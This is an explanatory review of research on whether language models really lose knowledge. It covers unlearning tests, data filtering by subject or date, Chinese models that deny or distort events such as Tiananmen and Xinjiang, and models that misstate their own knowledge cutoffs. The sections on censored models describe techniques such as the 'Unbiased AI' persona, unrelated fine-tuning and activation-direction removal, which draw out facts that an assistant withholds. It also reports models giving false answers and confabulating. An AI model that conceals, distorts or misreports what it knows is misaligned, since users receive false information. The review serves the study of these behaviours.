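Training an assistant to hide a fact leaves the fact in the network. Developers who want to protect private data, respect copyright or keep dangerous knowledge out of a model may need to remove the material instead. The surest way is to train a new network without it, but this is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, that adjust the trained network. Unlearning is hard to verify because a network that has lost a fact can give the same reply as one trained to hide it.

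### Forgetting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. They wanted it to predict what a network never trained on the books would predict. They could not simply penalise it for predicting the books' text correctly, because penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly make it worse at predicting how people introduce themselves.

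To approximate those predictions, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases from the books, along with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They recorded Llama's predictions on passages containing the substitutes, then trained it to make similar predictions on the original passages. They combined this with a second method, which identified words that became more likely after they trained a copy of the model further on the books.

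The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's original training. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. The probability that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to almost zero. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books.

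*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model more widely. The model scored 77% below ordinary Llama on the original measure, in which GPT-4 judged how familiar its continuations were with the books. But it did slightly better than ordinary Llama on short trivia questions about the books, and probes found the right answers to easy questions in its activations as accurately as in ordinary Llama's. The training had mainly changed how the model continued stories, which was also what the original measure tested.

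Tests of this kind can't distinguish unlearning from pretending not to know. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists one reply as correct unlearning even though the Llama model is playing ignorant. It "blinks innocently" and denies having heard of a time-travel device.

### When facts come back without being taught

Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, which brought its familiarity score close to ordinary Llama's. The result is hard to interpret because the model may have relearned some of the content from those sentences. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024).

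They began by defining removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the training data said so. If unlearning really removes the year, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Formally,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

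Nobody can directly compare a model trained to forget facts with one never taught them, so Deeb and Roger used sets of largely independent facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to the whole set, retrained the model on four-fifths of it and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning some of the years doesn't tell a model the others. If it gives the remaining years correctly, the information must have been in the weights all along, and retraining only undid a general tendency not to produce such answers.

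One test of this reasoning used randomly generated birth years for invented people. After training on four-fifths of them, a model that had never seen any of them before answered at most 31.2% of the questions about the rest correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts,

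with both models retrained in the same way. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested. Making the unlearning so strong that it badly damaged other abilities did not prevent the facts from returning.

The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 28 of the original 35 points, so about four-fifths of what the original model knew would still have survived.

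The random birth years were an exception. Deeb and Roger had to add these to the model by fine-tuning before removing them, and two of the three methods then left a recovery rate below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, experiments with planted facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is for facts from pretraining.

The test is much better at proving that a fact is present than that it is absent. If a network hid each fact in a different place, retraining it on some of them might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried a milder version by training a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%.

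### Better scores, but no proof of removal

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, found no newer unlearning method that reliably matches retraining a model without the material. It recommends treating higher benchmark scores as a sign of better suppression, which doesn't guarantee deletion.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) helps explain how a score can mislead. The researchers mixed the weights from before unlearning, θ₀, with those from after it, θᵤ:

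θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₀ + *t*θᵤ.

As *t* rose from 0 to 1, the model stopped reproducing passages word for word before it lost knowledge of their content. It could therefore pass a test of forgetting that checked only for copied wording while still answering questions about the content.

Because replies are such weak evidence, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing an unlearned model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the material. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign that doesn't require a retrained model. They ran a question about a subject with and without the identifying names, then subtracted the activations without names from those with names. They expected these differences to point in similar directions when the network contained knowledge of the subject and to scatter when it didn't.

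In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all nine measures separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the others concern several unrelated people, so some of the scatter may come from that difference rather than from the models' ignorance.

The researchers then applied five unlearning methods to three models. Models whose differences were more scattered afterwards tended to reveal less when given related context (a rank correlation of −0.51). But the sign of the correlation depended on how the researchers tried to recover the knowledge, so scattered activations do not show that a model has lost a fact.

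### Networks that never saw the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without documents about biology potentially relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents by excluding any that contained at least two terms from a list. The networks' general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

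A network can score well above chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the network rates each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered networks did no better than chance.

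For comparison, they took a network trained on the full data and applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's activations when it processes a forbidden subject. On the multiple-choice questions, this network scored slightly lower than the networks trained on filtered data. Anyone judging by that test alone would have thought it knew less than networks that had never seen the material.

Two further experiments showed the difference. In one, the researchers trained both kinds of network on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-breaking network quickly regained its knowledge of the forbidden biology, while the filtered networks did not improve. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the extra training had not taught the answers, so they must already have been in the circuit-breaking network's weights.

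In the other experiment, the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The filtered networks used it and did well, but the circuit-breaking network often still failed. Someone who has never studied a subject can still look up an answer in a textbook, so failing to use a supplied answer is a sign of suppression rather than ignorance.

The filtered networks also learned slowly when the researchers trained them on the missing subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as networks protected only by post-training. Deeb and Roger had objected that the speed of relearning is hard to interpret without a baseline, and an otherwise identical network that never saw the material provides one.

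*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an attempt to get similar resistance without filtering. The researchers suppressed a skill, such as Korean, and then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed one. Because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, it should not pick up knowledge that those outputs never reveal. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept, since it involved networks of at most 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of retraining.

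### Networks that stop in 1913 or 1930

Other researchers filter training data by date instead of subject. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose didn't make it write convincingly in the style of the period. After fine-tuning, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on old text.

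Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how much descriptions of 2,344 historical events surprised it, in bits per byte:

surprise = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

Surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while a modern Llama model showed no such rise. The researchers also asked several old-text models about individual events. The table shows how often the models' answers added correct information beyond what was in the question.

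| Model | Training data ends | Events before that date | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero is almost worthless as evidence of a clean cutoff, because the model could hardly recall events from its own period either. Talkie's score of 0.9% on 1,025 events after 1930 is strong evidence that it learned little about that period. This score does not show that any particular event is missing from the training data. Talkie also failed on nearly half of the events before 1930, so one failure only roughly halves the odds that the data covered an event.

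The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that Talkie, when asked whether a second world war was coming, said no because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." But Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, acknowledge that the model knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because material from after 1930 slipped through their filter. A forecast that sounds ignorant of later events is therefore weak evidence that the network has stored nothing about them.

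Without post-training, a model rarely produces admissions of ignorance on subjects unfamiliar to it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small network only on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, another measure of surprise, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But it used phrases such as "I do not know" in only 3.5% of its replies on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 8.3% on familiar ones. In the old texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer.

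The difference between those two percentages is only suggestive, since it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. But none of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested in three languages learned to express uncertainty when it lacked knowledge. A network that lacks a fact may therefore make up an answer, while an assistant trained to hide the same fact says it doesn't know.

### What a filter leaves behind

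Some facts in the documents a filter removes may survive elsewhere. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM knew of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to later volumes of periodicals that began before 1913. These volumes passed the filter because the library catalogue listed them under the year the series began.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had more trouble because collections of old Chinese books often don't give the books' dates. The first version of the model was supposed to know nothing from after 1840, but when given a list of emperors' reign names up to that year, it continued with the next one. Liu dated the books again and trained a new model on 12,262 of them. A search using signs of later writing that the filter had not used still found at least four books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes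 from 1924.

Tests on the new model did not reveal this contamination. Its surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For other modern models, the same ratio was about 1. The new model's relative surprise rose gradually from a low point in the 1770s, with no jump at 1840, and the court chronicles that dominate the training data for the period stop in 1820. The test measures how much text about a period the network was trained on, so a few leaked facts barely affect it.

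Even with a perfect filter, a network could still work out some facts. Liu had both versions complete a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for the train. The first wrote that it was "what is now called a train", while the second wrote that the name came from "the force of fire". The second answer is a reasonable guess from the words alone and requires no knowledge of railways.

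The same problem affects unlearning. A model may lose the fact that someone was born in France but still know that the person was born in Lyon and that Lyon is in France. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore checks the chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct the missing one. It scores a chain *P* by its weakest link,

*C*(*P*) = min *C*(*t*), over the facts *t* in *P*,

where *C* is the model's confidence. It counts the chain as broken if the model no longer knows at least one of those facts. *GONE* (2026) also tests neighbouring facts, to distinguish a refusal from deeper removal. Both can check only the connections that the evaluators have identified.

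Deeb and Roger limit their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Peleg and colleagues go further and use fictional authors that other researchers invented for a benchmark, because no earlier text could contain facts about them. But the benchmark came out in 2024, so a model trained later could have read it. Peleg and colleagues checked that all ten of their models scored 0% on its questions, which is reassuring but still tests only what the models say.

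## Chinese models asked about Tiananmen and Xinjiang

In the experiments on hidden and unlearned facts, researchers knew what to look for because they had altered the models. Chinese developers make a similar change for their own reasons, training models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects such as the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the Xinjiang region. Many of these developers release their models' weights, so outside researchers can examine the models.

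The restrictions have a legal basis. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes 2023 rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and many of them to pass a security assessment before release.

The models don't always repeat the official line. Researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B what happened to the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. In one run, it answered that the Chinese government doesn't restrict people for their connection to Liu. In another, it said that the authorities had monitored his family and that friends who spoke out had risked their careers.

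### Choosing the questions and the facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses this inconsistency to look for knowledge the assistant withholds. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (accurate), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the main tests.

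This procedure favours questions that produce false answers over questions the model always refuses. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen3 censors itself in general, or how much an examiner could recover on subjects it never discusses. But the selection shouldn't create false improvements, because the researchers collected new answers from the unaltered models for comparison.

To decide what a good answer should contain, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an American model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. Other models split its answers into single claims, removed duplicates and checked the rest. A claim became a reference fact if it passed the check and appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This produced over 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. One is that Liu helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. Another is that Czechoslovakia's Charter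 77 inspired the manifesto.

The method assumes that American models are right about these subjects and don't share the same mistakes. It also treats some judgements as facts, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a police operation in a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. A Chinese model gets no credit for a true detail that GPT-4.1 mini left out, and an invented detail lowers its count of facts only if it contradicts one of them.

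### Facts that appear after unrelated training

Training had the largest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that can also process images. The researchers collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as given if more answers stated it than contradicted it. By default, the model gave 26% of the reference facts and contradicted 44%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest, and the assistant reviews it candidly. In one, the assistant had refused to help a student game an English test. The training contained nothing on the censored subjects, but afterwards the model gave 73% of the facts and contradicted 20%.

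Answers that the training didn't contain must already have been in the weights, as Deeb and Roger argued about unlearning. The argument is weaker here because a model that has become more willing to criticise the Chinese government could guess some of the reference facts.

Honesty may not be what made the training work. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples, also made the models more truthful, but fine-tuning on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model did not. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original examples may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Starting the conversation with 16 questions and answers also helped, even when these were random chat. But telling Qwen3-VL-8B to be a neutral and accurate encyclopedia had almost no effect, and it still gave only 27% of the facts.

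### Changing the speaker

Casademunt and colleagues also had the network write as other characters. In the most successful version, the text read like an article about censorship. It showed a "Chinese AI" declining to answer the question, then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose answer the network wrote. The table shows what each speaker said over ten answers.

| Speaker | Qwen3-32B: facts given | Facts contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts given | Facts contradicted |
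|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 69% | 22% | 26% | 44% |
| The assistant, continuing an opening the researchers wrote | 77% | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| The user | 54% | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| The "Unbiased AI" | 85% | 8% | 61% | 22% |

The new character had an even greater effect on larger models. It raised the share of facts given from 26% to 87% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. DeepSeek wrote as the assistant that Xinjiang's Muslims enjoy full religious freedom, but as the Unbiased AI it described bans on fasting during Ramadan and on wearing veils.

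The change of character may not be the only reason the model gave more facts, because the article also dropped the dialogue format in which the assistant had learned to censor itself. A new character wasn't necessary either, since DeepSeek's ordinary assistant gave 92% of the facts after 16 unrelated factual questions and answers, slightly more than the Unbiased AI had.

Writing as the user had revealed two of the three planted secrets almost every time, but it made the Chinese models less informative. Casademunt and colleagues say this was because Qwen3-VL-8B tended to end the user's message after a few words, while Qwen3-32B usually finished the message and then wrote a reply, which it censored as usual.

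The transcripts suggest another explanation, which is that this user has no reason to know the answer, unlike a user whose own gender is the secret. Someone who asks a chatbot about Liu Xiaobo's family probably wants to find something out. In one transcript, the network had the user ask for details and explain, "I don't have easy access to sources outside China". But the article presents the Unbiased AI as a character that knows the facts and is willing to give them.

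### Recalling or guessing

The Unbiased AI might only be writing what people would expect a critic of China to say. A critic asked about religion in almost any authoritarian state could mention surveillance, closed places of worship and detained clergy, and would often be right. Some of the reference facts are this general, but others, such as the link between Charter 08 and Charter 77, would be very hard to guess. The published percentages count both kinds equally, so they overstate how much specific knowledge the new character brought out.

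Names are a better test. Liu Xiaobo's wife is the poet Liu Xia. Of Qwen3-32B's three sample answers as the Unbiased AI, two named her correctly and one didn't name her. Casademunt and colleagues also tested a version of the model with weights edited to stop it refusing requests. That version named her as Liu Xia in one sample answer, Zhang Lili in another and Zhao Weigui in a third. The answer that called her Zhang Lili still got credit for 11 reference facts, because it correctly described house arrest and surveillance.

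The correct name is strong evidence that the network encodes it, since a guessing model would be unlikely to produce it repeatedly. The wrong names look like confabulation. Removing the tendency to refuse made the model willing to give details whether or not it could recall them, much as turning up the "known answer" features made Claude name random sports for Michael Batkin. Three samples per method are too few to show that the Unbiased AI invents less. A better test would be to ask the same character about arrests and crackdowns that never happened. If it described those just as confidently, its general claims about real events would be weak evidence of stored knowledge.

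*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a more extreme case of invention in another Qwen model. Frank calculated the average difference between the activations for sensitive questions and for matched questions on other subjects, then removed that direction from the activations. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its 96 answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the direction also carries knowledge of the subject. If so, the wrong answers result from damage done by the intervention and are not evidence that the network never learned about Tiananmen.

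Frank reports that three other models answered accurately after the equivalent direction was removed. But the published percentages imply that 15 of their 32 answers were accurate before the removal and 17 after it, which is very little evidence that removing the direction released hidden knowledge.

### Judging their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model a question and the answer it had given, said another model had written the answer, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In a second test, they continued the original conversation and asked the assistant whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers caught and the share of true answers accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

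| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 96% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86% | 83% |
| The same model, asked about what it had just said | 75% | 34% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71% | 83% |

Qwen3-32B did almost as well as the uncensored model when its answers were presented as someone else's. It flagged 81% of its false answers and 8% of its true ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is false by about 10. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 96% of its false answers and 29% of its true ones, so its flags multiply the odds by only about 3. When asked directly about its own words, the smaller model confessed after 52% of true answers but only 21% of false ones, so a confession made it less likely that the answer was false.

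These judgements are better evidence than the Unbiased AI's answers in one respect, because the model has to reject the official version and not just produce a critical one. But the false answers often share a recognisable style, with phrases about what the government "has always been committed to", and the instructions said the examiner was looking for lies and bias. A model could therefore do well by spotting official language without knowing the facts. Testing it on true statements in the official style and false ones in the style of a human rights report would show whether it knows the facts or only recognises the style.

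The probes are weaker evidence. The researchers trained them on pairs in which the assistant makes the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, after an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probe had to use the activations during the statement to tell which instruction the model had received. It may therefore have learned to detect an instruction to deceive instead of falsehood, and von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion in other probes. On the ten practice questions, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 for both models, close to chance. The 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B may also be imprecise, since the published rates are consistent with a test set of only about 31 true answers.

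### Two versions of the same events

A model that denies the camps in Xinjiang may be repeating what it learned. The denial would then be a falsehood in good faith, like the assistant's outdated claim that France are the world champions. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that such learning is quite possible. They compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

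Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B, an American model, on some of the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time, although nobody had trained it to conceal anything.

Training text does not fully explain how Chinese models answer, however. Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the language of the training data isn't the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on less sensitive subjects, so it doesn't come from a general tendency to refuse. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the gap.

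Other evidence points more directly to post-training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on sensitive topics in Chinese politics. It did not break down on those topics when the same procedure was used on a pair of Llama 2 models. Post-training therefore changed how Qwen processes these topics in particular.

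Most likely, the networks learned both versions of events from their training data, and post-training made the assistant favour the official one. This would explain why a change of speaker or some unrelated training can bring out the other version. Under this explanation, the recovered facts are evidence that the networks encode what happened, but not that they represent the official version as false.

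The balance may differ from one fact to another. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities that an eight-billion-parameter model assigned to true and false statements. The model strongly favoured the true statement that the government sent troops against civilians in 1989. But it favoured a false claim of openness, such as that Chinese schools discuss the events freely, over the true statement that the authorities censor discussion of them.

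Training a new model on a censored model's answers doesn't necessarily pass the censorship on. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". If DeepSeek's answers didn't contain this information, the new model must have learned it in its own earlier training, and its answer is not evidence of what DeepSeek's network encodes.

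### Refusals, slanted answers and languages

Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of their questions in Chinese, while the American models refused at most 3%. Some refusals come from outside the network. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where DeepSeek's online service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A separate filter can block a reply in this way, so an examiner can't learn anything about the weights from the message.

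Other failures may reflect real ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some models decline to answer, saying they don't know the politician in question, which may be true. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. This could equally be evasion or confabulation. Decades of censorship have removed much political material from Chinese websites, and a model trained mostly on what remains may have learned little about him.

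Counting refusals can also make a model look more open than it is. Frank asked several generations of Qwen 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none. But an automated judge gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for following the party's line. The judge was probably too severe, since on another set of answers it found evasion in 45% and a human reader found it in only 16%. Even so, counting only refusals would have missed the slant.

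Small tests can also exaggerate censorship. When Frank used eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than comparable Western ones. With 32 questions, the difference was 9 points. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) put 50 well-documented criticisms of China to 19 models from various countries, and ten of the models treated the criticisms much like other political claims.

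The models' answers often depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government study from December 2025, found that this later Kimi model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Frank found a sharper contrast in GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu. In English, it answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail. In Chinese, it refused three of 16, including some about Tiananmen.

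Asking in another language is therefore a simple way to check whether a model knows what it refuses to discuss, without a new character or access to the weights. GLM-Z1's English answers show that its network encodes the history that the assistant won't discuss in Chinese. A poor answer in Chinese is harder to interpret than a refusal, because a network that learned a fact mainly from English text may have trouble recalling it in Chinese even if nobody trained it to hide the fact.

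## Models that misstate their own knowledge cutoff

Chinese developers have a reason to make their models withhold certain facts, but assistants also understate what they know when nobody wants to hide anything. For example, when asked how recent its information was, xAI's Grok-4 said its training data ended in late 2023, although it could answer most questions about news from 2024.

"Knowledge cutoff" can mean the date the developer publishes, the date the assistant gives when asked, or the date researchers can measure by finding where the model's correct answers stop. The table shows all three for models tested in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025).

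| Model | Developer's date, as the researchers list it | Date the model gave | Measured drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
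| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

(The paper gives both months for Grok-4's answer in different places.)

Even the developer's stated cutoff date is less exact than it looks. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while some of the human ratings used in post-training are more recent. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists them as February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data.

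### Where the stated date comes from

A network has no record of when its developers collected its training data, and very little of that data could include the date when collection would end. When a user asks for the cutoff, the network produces a likely answer, as it does for any other question. That answer could come from several sources.

One possible source of wrong cutoff dates is training text about older models. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. GPT-OSS-120B and OpenChat 3.5 gave the same month, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two answers. Models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI gave October 2023, which is OpenAI's date for GPT-4o. These models may have learned the dates from web pages about OpenAI's models or from conversations with them, which could also lead a model to name the wrong maker. The matches are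 only suggestive, since nobody has removed such text from the training data to see whether the answers change.

Experimental evidence suggests that post-training examples affect how a model answers a closely related question, what year it is now. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), the base version of OLMo2 1B, a small open model, gave very different years depending on the wording of the question. After fine-tuning on sample conversations, its answer was always 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the examples and repeated the fine-tuning, its answer was 2223.

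A system prompt can also supply the cutoff date. GPT-4o normally gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues added a system prompt stating that its cutoff was November 2023, the model referred to its "last update in November 2023" and correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The October cutoff it normally stated may have been suppressing a fact the network encoded. But newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed the day.

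### Finding where correct answers stop

To measure a cutoff, researchers need questions that a model can't answer by reasoning from earlier events. Pęzik and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. Their rules allow a question about the date of an actor's unexpected death but exclude one about the date of Cinco de Mayo, which is the same every year.

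They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model compared the answers with the correct ones and scored them from 0 to 2. The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden changes. In its simplest form, PELT chooses the breaks that minimise

Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + *β* × number of breaks,

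where a segment is a stretch between breaks and *β* is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Suppose that a model scores 2 on five questions in a row and 0 on the next five. With no break, the average is 1 and the total is 10. A break in the middle reduces the squared differences to zero and leaves only the penalty, so the algorithm adds it if *β* is below 10.

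Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024. By the start of 2025 its scores had fallen sharply, and its refusal rate had risen from 6.5% to 77%. The measured cutoff matches xAI's, so the cutoff the model stated was off by roughly a year.

GPT-OSS-120B misstated its cutoff by a wider margin. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, two years after the cutoff it gave. OpenAI gives an even later cutoff. The score may have fallen before then because the training data included too little text from 2024 for the model to answer questions about that year reliably.

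Some models give a cutoff date that is too late. Of the 34 models in which PELT found a break, about 20 gave a date before their last break, but nine gave a later one. Llama 3.3 gave the same cutoff date as Meta, although its scores had collapsed about three months before that date.

### Missing knowledge or trained refusals

One date may not be enough to describe a model's knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the later drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, which Anthropic followed with more selective updates.

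Their own results also show a break within a week of Claude's, in February 2023, for at least twelve models from eight other companies. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a round of training at almost the same time. The questions may instead have become harder at that point, or the web text that all these companies use may cover later events less well. In either case, the break is weak evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude.

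Refusals also make the scores hard to interpret, because the benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If post-training has taught an assistant to decline questions about events after a certain date, its score will fall at that date even if the network has encoded later news. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its cutoff as July 2024, while Google gives it as January 2025. The model's score dropped in June 2024, and it refused 99% of the questions about later events. The network may have learned little about the months between June 2024 and January 2025, or the assistant may be declining to discuss events it could describe.

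GPT-OSS-120B's drop is better evidence of missing knowledge, because the model refused only 32% of the later questions and got most of the others wrong. Refusals also don't always begin at the cutoff. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) found in *TiEBe* that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff.

### Dating a network by its predictions

Researchers can avoid refusals by measuring how well a network predicts dated text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did this with perplexity, a measure of surprise that for a text of *n* tokens is

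perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

If the network gives each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" measured models' perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. It treated the month with the lowest average perplexity as a model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, this was March 2020, exactly when the Pile's creators had copied Wikipedia. For RedPajama it was 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

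Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons for such gaps. Recent collections of web pages still contain a lot of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia articles. Filters that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly. A network can therefore train on an old version of an article many times and the newest version only once.

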